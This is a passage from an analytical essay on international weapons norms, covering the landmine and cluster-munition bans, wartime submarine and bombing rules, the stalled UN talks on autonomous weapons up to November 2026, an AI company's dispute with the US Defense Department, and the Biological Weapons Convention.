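The timing helped as well. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, concludes that such campaigns need governments that are unsure of their policy, a chance to reframe the issue, a lot of money and strong partners. The landmine campaign had all four. The Soviet army had withdrawn, so NATO members no longer had much reason to want minefields in Central Europe. Price's account explains well how campaigners used this opportunity, but a campaign that began in 1982 would probably have failed.

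### What the landmine ban has achieved

Since the Mine Ban Treaty took effect in 1999, its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Monitors recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, even though their record-keeping had improved.

The number has risen since. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Civilians made up 84 percent of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Many of the Syrians were refugees returning to land mined years earlier, so a rise in casualties doesn't necessarily mean that armies are laying more mines.

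These totals also include casualties from bombs that failed to explode and from mines that armed groups build themselves. A treaty among governments was never likely to have much influence on those groups. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines 1,540, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025). Casualties from factory-made mines had tripled since 2020.

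As of late 2025, 31 countries had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, according to the campaign's annual report, Landmine Monitor (2025). These countries hold most of the world's remaining mines. Older estimates put Russia's stock alone at about 26 million. Governments still hold millions of mines, according to a UN report summarised in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

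For a long time the ban seemed to restrain some countries that hadn't joined it too. Legal exports of antipersonnel mines nearly stopped in the mid-1990s. The United States used almost none in its long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to Korea. In most years of the 2010s, monitors found only a handful of governments laying new mines. This suggests the stigma had spread beyond the treaty's members, although the United States had air power and surveillance that reduced its need for minefields.

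American restraint has since weakened. In November 2024, days before the treaty's members met in Cambodia for a review conference, the Biden administration decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes mine survivors protesting against the decision at the conference. The Trump administration reversed the remaining limits in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that researchers have found visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. Even if confirmed, this would not violate the treaty, because it covers only antipersonnel mines and the United States isn't a party.

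### Cluster munitions and the war in Ukraine

The campaigners used the same method against cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and then behave much like mines. After talks in the CCW stalled in 2006, Norway started separate negotiations, and governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. More than 110 countries have joined, but not the United States, Russia or Ukraine.

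Russia used cluster munitions in Ukraine from the first days of its invasion in 2022, and Ukraine used them as well, though less often. American officials criticised Russia's use of them. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send American cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running out of ordinary shells. He called it a very difficult decision. Britain, Canada and Spain, which belong to the treaty banning cluster munitions, said they opposed using such weapons, but none of them imposed a serious penalty on the United States or Ukraine.

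Lithuania's parliament voted a year later to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to do so. It had never owned such weapons, but its government argued that a small country next to Russia and Belarus couldn't safely rule them out. More recently, Thailand has admitted using cluster munitions, according to ICBL-CMC, which campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Other governments condemned any use.

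### Five countries leave

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first countries to leave the landmine treaty. All five are close to Russia and cited the changed security situation in the region as their reason. Finland plans to start making a million antipersonnel mines in 2028, and Poland wants almost 15 million from its own factories, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies.

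Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty says that a country at war remains bound until the war is over. Instead, Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Landmine Monitor rejects the suspension on the grounds that the treaty has no provision for one and clearly applies in wartime, according to UN News (2025). By 2026 the Monitor was reporting that Ukraine was making mines with 3D printers and dropping them from drones.

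None of this looks like a taboo. Ministers in five democracies publicly proposed a forbidden weapon, parliaments debated and approved it by large majorities, and the politicians were not disgraced. Under a taboo, the proposal alone would have caused outrage, but most Finnish and Polish voters seem to have considered mines a sensible precaution. Other treaty members expressed regret but kept cooperating with the five on defence.

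The departing governments still acted as though the rule mattered. They gave the required six months' notice, and Finland promised to use mines responsibly. Ukraine offered a legal argument for its conduct, which it would not have bothered to do if it saw no norm. Cambodia, which remains a member, has denied Thai accusations that it laid new mines on their border in 2025, and a denial usually indicates a stronger prohibition than an excuse does. So mines do carry some stigma, but in Eastern Europe fear of Russia easily outweighed it.

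No country has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, though Finland and Poland face the same Russian army and Russia is accused of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. One reason this ban has held better than the ban on mines is that gas had been in disrepute for most of a century. Another is that mines are more useful than gas for defending a long land border. Campaigners against mines had also objected mainly to unmarked ones that killed civilians in poor countries after a war. A government that promises to map its minefields and clear them afterwards can say that this objection doesn't apply to it, much as Dulles said that small nuclear warheads need not destroy cities.

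Finland and Poland were also late and reluctant members, joining only in 2012, when Russia seemed less threatening and nearly all their allies had signed. Finnemore and Sikkink say that countries that join during a cascade often do so to belong and to look respectable. The landmine treaty suggests that such members are the most likely to leave when membership becomes a disadvantage. Still, 162 countries remain in the treaty, including Lebanon, which joined recently during a conflict.

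### Submarines and bombers

Governments had tried to restrict useful weapons before, and two of those attempts failed completely in the Second World War.

During the First World War, German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships, many without warning. Britain wanted to abolish submarines after the war but could not persuade France. The powers instead agreed on rules for using them, in a London treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936. Almost fifty countries, including Germany, accepted the protocol. A submarine was not allowed to sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless land or another ship was near and the weather was good.

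The rule was fairly clear, had wide support and protected civilians. But a submarine has no room for a ship's crew, and it is easy to sink while it waits on the surface. Britain also armed its merchant ships and told them to radio the position of any submarine they saw. Following the rule therefore meant giving up surprise, which was the submarine's main advantage.

On 3 September 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* and killed more than 110 people. The submarine's captain had broken his orders. Germany denied responsibility and briefly made its orders stricter, so the rule against sinking such ships without warning still had some force. The German navy then pressed for one exception after another, and by August 1940 its submarines could sink almost anything near Britain without warning. The United States had gone to war in 1917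 largely over such attacks, but within hours of Pearl Harbor in December 1941 it ordered its own submarines to sink Japanese shipping on sight.

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but declined to base his sentence on this, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed that US submarines had done the same in the Pacific. The rules had clearly stopped working as a standard, since the judges would not punish even a defeated enemy for breaking them.

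The rules on bombing were weaker from the start. Lawyers meeting in The Hague drafted a code in 1923 that would have forbidden bombing to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted it. At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, several countries proposed abolishing bombers. Britain wanted to keep them for bombing rebels in its empire, which it called police work in outlying regions. Germany walked out of the conference in 1933, and the effort collapsed.

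In 1939 the only limits left on bombing were promises. On 1 September President Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed, though Germany was already bombing Polish towns. In the west both sides mostly kept to military targets until May 1940, when German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and Britain began bombing industrial targets in the Ruhr.

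British crews had to fly at night to survive, but they usually could not find their targets in the dark. A government study in August 1941 found that, of the crews who reported attacking, only about one in three had come within five miles of the target. The air force could either stop bombing Germany, when it had few other ways to fight, or aim at something large enough to hit. In February 1942 it received orders to aim at the morale of German civilians, particularly industrial workers.

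Legro's explanation is that armed forces escalate with the weapons they like and make excuses not to use the ones they dislike, and it fits both collapses well. The British air force had argued for twenty years that bombing won wars, and German submarine officers believed the same of attacks on trade. No comparable group of officers argued for gas, or for blinding lasers in 1995.

Violations of the bombing rule were also easy to excuse. Cities contain factories, railways and barracks, so each side could describe almost any raid as an attack on a military target that had gone wrong. The use of gas was much easier to recognize. But the submarine rule was very clear, and it failed just as badly. A clear rule makes violations easier to notice, but it does little to stop a navy that believes it will lose the war if it complies.

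These failures were temporary. In 1977 governments adopted a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that forbids attacks on civilians and treats bombing a whole town as an indiscriminate attack. By then guided bombs were making it possible to destroy a factory without destroying the streets around it, so the old rule was easier to obey.

### Why some weapons never get a campaign

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch backed the landmine and laser campaigns. Most proposals never get such backing. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Charli Carpenter examines why large organisations take up some causes and ignore others that seem just as serious.

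Campaigning organisations don't choose causes only by how many people are hurt, since they took up blinding lasers, which had hardly hurt anyone. Carpenter talked to people who work for these organisations and found that, besides a cause's merits, they considered whether it fitted their existing work, whether another group already dealt with it, who was proposing it and whether they could win. A few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. When one of them adopts a cause, smaller groups, donors and journalists take it as a sign that the cause is serious, and when it declines, they usually turn to other causes.

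One of her cases is a campaign to make armies compensate civilians they harm without breaking the law. The victims were numerous and innocent, but many organisations focused on violations of the laws of war and had trouble fitting lawful harm into their work.

At the 1994 preparatory talks where lasers were discussed, Sweden also proposed a protocol on naval mines and Switzerland one on small-calibre bullets. Doswald-Beck writes that the two proposals received very little attention and that the ICRC decided to give priority to lasers. Neither proposal became a protocol at the review conference.

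Carpenter convincingly explains which causes get a hearing. It is harder to tell how much the gatekeepers affect the outcome, because they prefer causes they expect to win. If they mostly pick weapons that armies can do without, their campaigns will succeed more often than others even if their support makes little difference. Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2012, after a small group of academics had been warning about them for several years. These weapons are a harder case because the armies developing them want them very much.

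## Autonomous weapons: a long campaign and no treaty

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who launches it may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains in a guide to the debate. Campaigners began trying to ban these weapons when hardly any army had them, and used much of what had worked against landmines and blinding lasers. They have since won repeated votes at the United Nations by wide margins, but governments have not even agreed to negotiate a treaty.

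### From a scientists' committee to the United Nations

In September 2009 the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The United States was then flying remotely piloted drones over Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the four worried that armies would next remove the pilot. Sparrow had already argued, in a 2007 essay called *Killer Robots*, that if such a machine committed a war crime, there might be nobody a court could fairly punish. The programmer wouldn't have chosen the victim, the commander couldn't have predicted the act, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

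The committee had good arguments but little access to governments. It gained a much stronger ally in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a pre-emptive ban. Within days the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which it had been preparing separately. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The lack of a requirement that a person approve each attack has been central to the argument since.

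In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Its founders included Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign. Governments took up the subject unusually fast. The parties to the CCW, the 1980 convention under which states had banned blinding lasers, held a first meeting of experts in May 2014. Five states there, none of them a leading developer of military robots, supported a pre-emptive ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican.

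In July 2015, more than a thousand robotics and AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter warned that such weapons would be cheap and easy to copy, and would end up with terrorists and dictators. Like the atomic scientists' warnings of 1945, it came from people who understood the technology and had some professional interest in its reputation.

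The talks then slowed. A formal group of government experts began meeting in 2017, and in 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles that required no army to change anything. These included that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses a handful of major military powers of exploiting the CCW's consensus rule to block every proposal for binding rules. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign, so it is not a neutral source, but the blocking is not in dispute. In November 2023 the parties told the experts only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

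### The votes in New York

In 2023, supporters of a treaty began using the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. That October, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for new law, and Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign is now called. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject followed within weeks.

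The UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, voted on a new resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2024 resolution passed by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 resolution asked the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish its list of elements for a possible agreement, with a view to negotiating later. It passed by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, as the campaign reported in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that called for negotiations outright, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, so support did not fall as the request became stronger.

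More than four-fifths of the UN's members are therefore on record in favour, far above Finnemore and Sikkink's suggested tipping point of one-third. But the five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, and China was among nine abstainers, according to *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel. At least three of those five and China are critical states for any ban. The United States had voted for the first resolution in 2023. A vote for negotiations also commits a government to little, since it can still object to every clause once talks begin.

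China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have ripened", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls a carefully cultivated ambiguity. This position lets China side with the majority in speeches while continuing its programmes.

### Geneva, November 2026

The experts had meanwhile been working on a draft, which their Dutch chair revised from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 countries saying that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 the number of countries had passed 70. The convention itself moved more slowly. The annual meeting of its parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors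 the talks.

On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on the experts' text, which defined lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC (2026) had urged them beforehand not to weaken the definition, because every other provision depended on it. The definition survived, but American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

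The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. The conference meets only every five years, and this one was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign wanted the negotiations finished in a year. The United States had proposed in early October to spend five years on a document with no legal force.

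Russia began by demanding limits on the participation of the European Union and non-governmental organisations, which delayed the start of the talks, as The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports. Several formal meetings never took place, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and much of the bargaining moved behind closed doors.

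Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of the last night. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, which may colour his judgements, but he is precise about the wording. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main clauses were all in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. On Friday afternoon the draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Later versions called for a protocol, then for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then for the same instrument without the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions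 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could still be a binding protocol. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a significant achievement but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, said the work would clarify which weapons states could prohibit and which they could only regulate, a question still open after more than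 a decade of talks.

Accounts differ on who is to blame. Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russians stalled in bad faith while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. Both accounts may be right, since a government that opposes binding rules doesn't need to obstruct them if another government already is. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters, names Israel as a third opponent.

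Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred an agreement without legal force, according to the same *Guardian* reports, and this less noticed group may matter more in the long run. Yet a United Nations (2025) working paper lists France and Germany among the states submitting a joint position to the parties, after the 42 countries had said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument". Governments that wanted different things had evidently been able to support that vague word, as they had "human dignity" in the UN's declaration on cloning.

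### Leaving the room

Roughly 100 of the CCW's 128 parties supported binding rules. Løvold thinks the serious ones must now write a treaty outside the CCW, as the landmine campaign's supporters did. The UN General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote.

Supporters could also seek a new protocol within the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8, under which any party can propose one in writing. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. Supporters appear to have that majority. But Article 8 also says that states adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention, which they did by consensus in 1980, so opponents might again claim a veto.

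It is harder to say what a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would achieve. For years the landmine ban influenced some countries that had not joined it, mostly because they could do without mines. The countries that would stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons are spending heavily on them, and several likely members fear their neighbours. In Geneva, Ukraine reportedly expressed support for a new protocol while its arms companies were developing swarms of autonomous drones.

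### A function, not an object

Landmine campaigners could show people a mine, or a photograph of a child who had stepped on one. Autonomy is harder to show because it is a way of operating a weapon, and an autonomous weapon may look exactly like one that is not. A software change could let a drone steered by a pilot search for its own targets later the same day. Outsiders often cannot tell from public information how involved a person was in a particular attack.

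This has already obscured one possible breach. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before, and that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen targets on their own or killed anyone. This may have been the first attack in which weapons chose their own targets. Governments barely reacted, and it is hard to see what they could have condemned, since nobody could show what had happened. In Syria, by contrast, inspectors could confirm that sarin had been used by finding traces of it.

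The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think the campaign was slow to face this problem. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they compare it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and conclude that it modelled itself on those successes without adapting to a different kind of issue. The older campaigns could name an object and point to particular injuries, whereas this one began with no single object and hardly any documented victims. The same technology also has civilian uses, and it has military uses that few people mind. A rule that fits the problem would require people to keep control over the choice of target, instead of listing hardware that armies may not own.

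This is a persuasive diagnosis of the landmine model, but the campaign against laser weapons succeeded with almost no victims to show. It could name the effect it wanted to ban in one word, "blinding", and armies could do without the weapon.

Automated defences make the line even harder to draw. Since 1980 US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. Other countries have similar systems on ships, on tanks and around cities. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, but they mostly shoot at missiles and shells, and very few campaigners want to abolish them. A campaign to stop machines from ever attacking on their own therefore has to make an exception for machines that have done so for decades, and its rule can no longer be a simple ban.

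The ICRC proposes banning two kinds of autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. One ban would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects their users cannot adequately foresee or control. The other would cover weapons that attack people directly, which the ICRC calls anti-personnel autonomous weapons, a name plainly borrowed from anti-personnel mines. The second ban rests on a much better distinction. Predictability is a matter of degree, and every government will say that its own weapons are predictable, but whether software searches for human bodies or for missiles is a factual question, at least for anyone allowed to inspect it. Even this distinction is not always clear, because a weapon that targets tanks also kills the people inside them.

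Autonomous weapons are also useful, as armies are now discovering in the field. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between drones and their pilots. A drone that can lock onto a target and finish the attack by itself can get through when jamming would bring down a piloted one. In the simplest version, a person has already picked the target and the software flies only the last few hundred metres. In the next version, the software picks among several vehicles. Each step is small and brings an obvious benefit, so an army may cross the line into full autonomy without realising it. According to AFP, Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect. Ukrainian manufacturers expect their reconnaissance drones to fly without operators but say that people will still decide on strikes. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*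 treats autonomous weapons as something that already exists and is spreading fast.

The campaign originally demanded a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, but that is no longer possible. Like the landmine campaign, it is now asking states to give up weapons their soldiers have learned to rely on.

Governments do not act as if autonomous weapons were shameful. North Korea boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system in the same month as the Geneva conference. But governments do seem embarrassed by the suggestion that nobody is in charge. Officials who oppose a treaty still usually promise that humans will exercise judgement or remain responsible. This looks like the start of a norm about conduct, with very little stigma attached to any weapon.

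### Civilian harm or human dignity

Campaigners have made two main arguments, and they pull in different directions.

The first argument for a ban is that machines will kill the wrong people. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to call off an attack if it would do too much harm to civilians for the military gain. A sensor may mistake a farmer with a rake for a soldier with a rifle, and software may lack the judgement to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch points out that people tolerate mistakes by technology in daily life, but that a mistake on the battlefield may kill someone. This argument bases the ban on a rule that every army accepts, as the landmine campaign did.

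In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), Rosert and Sauer warn that the argument that autonomous weapons can't distinguish civilians from combatants depends on the current limits of the technology. Software might learn to recognise a child, which a buried mine never will. If developers produce a weapon that identifies civilians better than soldiers can, the argument becomes a case for using it. Rosert and Sauer therefore want campaigners to lead with the claim that a machine which kills a person reduces that person to a data point and cannot understand what it is doing. This objection would hold however accurate the machine became, and it applies to killing soldiers as well as civilians.

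The dignity argument is more durable, but also easier to dispute. An artillery shell understands no more than an autonomous weapon does, and a soldier killed by a shell does not obviously die with more dignity. Defenders of the argument reply that a human decided to fire the shell at something. But a human also decided to launch the drone, so the difference must lie in how specific the decision was, and a gunner shelling a wood at night may have less information about who is in it than a drone's sensors collect. I think some of the argument survives, because failing to see one's victims is different from building a system so that nobody ever has to consider them, though diplomats can easily ignore that difference.

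Opponents of a treaty, including Russia, argue that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Several other delegations in Geneva agreed. A commander who releases any weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already breaking the law. Countries that joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review any new weapon for legality before they use it. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat existing law or forbid weapons that comply with it.

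The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the strongest argument that machines might harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, rage, exhaustion and revenge, none of which a robot feels. Because a robot need not protect itself, it can also hold fire until a target is confirmed. The United States told the CCW's experts in 2018 that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. If that is true, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and anyone who supports a ban to protect civilians has to address this argument.

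Autonomous weapons might make fewer errors than soldiers, but armies have published little that would let anyone check. The record of automated defences is mixed. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet in Iraq after their software misidentified the aircraft, killing three airmen, although human crews were supposed to be supervising. A machine that made fewer errors per strike could also kill more civilians in total if it made strikes so easy that armies carried out many more of them. And saying that existing law is enough does not really answer Sparrow's objection about responsibility, because a law against reckless attacks is of little use when a machine kills a family and nobody was reckless.

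### What the public objects to

Public opinion has a legal role here that it did not have for the atomic bomb. Campaigners argue that if the public finds autonomous weapons abhorrent, that is a reason to think them unlawful. They cite the Martens clause, an old provision in the laws of war that protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case.

In simple polls, most people oppose fully autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans found 55 percent against them and 26 percent in favour. An Ipsos poll for the campaign against them, published in 2021, found 61 percent opposed across 28 countries. But simple polls also made the nuclear taboo look strong, and it looked weaker once researchers described a war in which keeping to it would lead to American deaths.

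*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, reports two experiments on Americans. In the first, he asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons, and varied whether respondents read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. In the second, he asked about using the weapons, and varied what they would achieve. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if others were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Governments will make both arguments in any real debate. Horowitz concluded that nobody should claim to know the public conscience from answers to questions asked without such context.

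Kevin Young and Carpenter found in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among the keenest viewers, the link was stronger when the survey prompted them to think about popular culture before asking about weapons. The first result is only a correlation, and people who dislike robots may enjoy films in which robots are the villains. Still, it suggests how the phrase "killer robots" works. Campaigners have few real victims to show, so they have linked their cause to fictional ones. That wins attention with little effort, but it also lets officials say that the actual weapon, a small drone with a camera, has nothing to do with the Terminator.

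*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, is the most useful experiment for the campaign's choice of argument. They tested how much three common objections moved a large sample of Americans: that the machines have accidents, that nobody is responsible when things go wrong, and that automated killing is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. They found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more opposed.

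This complicates Rosert and Sauer's advice, because the dignity argument seems to persuade the public less than the argument about error rates, even though better technology could undermine only the latter. Their advice may still hold for persuading governments, which was their subject, since lawyers and bishops may respond to dignity more than survey respondents do. Pope Leo XIV, for instance, has spoken out against the weapons. But if most people's aversion is a belief about error rates, it is a judgement about performance rather than a taboo.

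### Human control of nuclear launch

Rival states have agreed on one narrow rule about machines and killing, which is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had already said it of their own arsenals in 2022, but China had not joined them until then.

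A rule that humans must make any decision to launch nuclear weapons is easier to agree on than the rules discussed in the CCW talks. It covers one decision, and everyone can understand the difference between a person making it and a machine making it. Very few governments need to agree. Above all, they give up nothing by agreeing, since hardly any leader wants to let a computer start a nuclear war, and no branch of the armed forces is asking for it. By most accounts, even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s to allow retaliation after the country's leaders were dead, left the last step to officers in a bunker.

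The statement has no legal force, neither side can check the other's compliance, and Russia was not part of it. It also does not cover the more likely uses of AI in nuclear decisions, such as analysing early-warning data or advising a president who has ten minutes to choose. A leader could therefore formally make the decision while relying on a machine for every fact behind it. The statement's main value is as a precedent, and there has been one modest attempt to extend it. According to *The Guardian*, American officials said during the Geneva conference that President Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons at that week's Asia-Pacific summit. The officials still declined to support a binding treaty.

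### A supplier says no

In early 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, tried to impose a limit on autonomous weapons that governments had not. It supplied its model Claude to the US Defense Department, including for classified work. The department wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their systems, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them, and it refused.

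The department's position was that elected governments and the law decide how an army fights, and that a contractor has no veto. This is a serious point, and people who cheer a company for refusing might feel differently about one that refused to supply weapons they thought necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that today's AI models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable, and he did not say that they were wrong in themselves.

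Even the most prominent refusal so far, Anthropic's, was based on error rates, so the objection could lapse as the company's own products improve. That makes it a weak basis for a taboo, though it may be the more honest position for a company that sells to the military.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Employees at rival companies signed letters supporting Anthropic's restrictions. The government punished a company for upholding a limit, which is the reverse of what happens under an established taboo.

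Hours after the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the terms also barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's policy is still the directive that calls for appropriate human judgement, and the department decides what is appropriate.

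## AI-assisted design of biological weapons

Biological weapons carry a much stronger stigma than autonomous weapons, which few governments are ashamed of developing. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*, no state today says that it has or wants biological weapons, or that using them in war is legitimate. People who want to keep AI out of germ warfare can therefore build on an existing taboo. But that taboo developed among governments, and much of the worry about AI is that individuals might use it to do what once took a government.

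### Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned gas and, at Poland's suggestion, germ weapons, which hardly anyone had tried to make. It banned only the use of these weapons in war. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all built germ weapons programmes.

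President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, saying that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He said the United States would destroy its stocks, study germs only for defence, and never use biological weapons, even in retaliation. He also took a step towards ratifying the Geneva Protocol in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969).

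Conscience was only one of Nixon's reasons for renouncing biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013), a case study on the Virtual Biosecurity Center's site, attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, had argued that germs added nothing to an arsenal that included nuclear weapons, and that a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people mostly benefited weaker countries. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

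The administration also stopped treating chemical and biological weapons as one category, which was the reverse of grafting. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two programmes separately. This helped because the United States could give up biological weapons, which its generals did not much want, while keeping its nerve gas and continuing to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

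The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons in any circumstances. The drafters wrote in the preamble, which the National Academies reproduce, that using them would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". They defined the weapons by purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

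Nobody inspects the laboratory to see which it is doing. Governments began negotiating an inspection system in the 1990s, but in early 2001 they still disagreed widely on issues including how much inspectors could see, according to the same encyclopaedia entry. That summer the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

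### The Soviet programme
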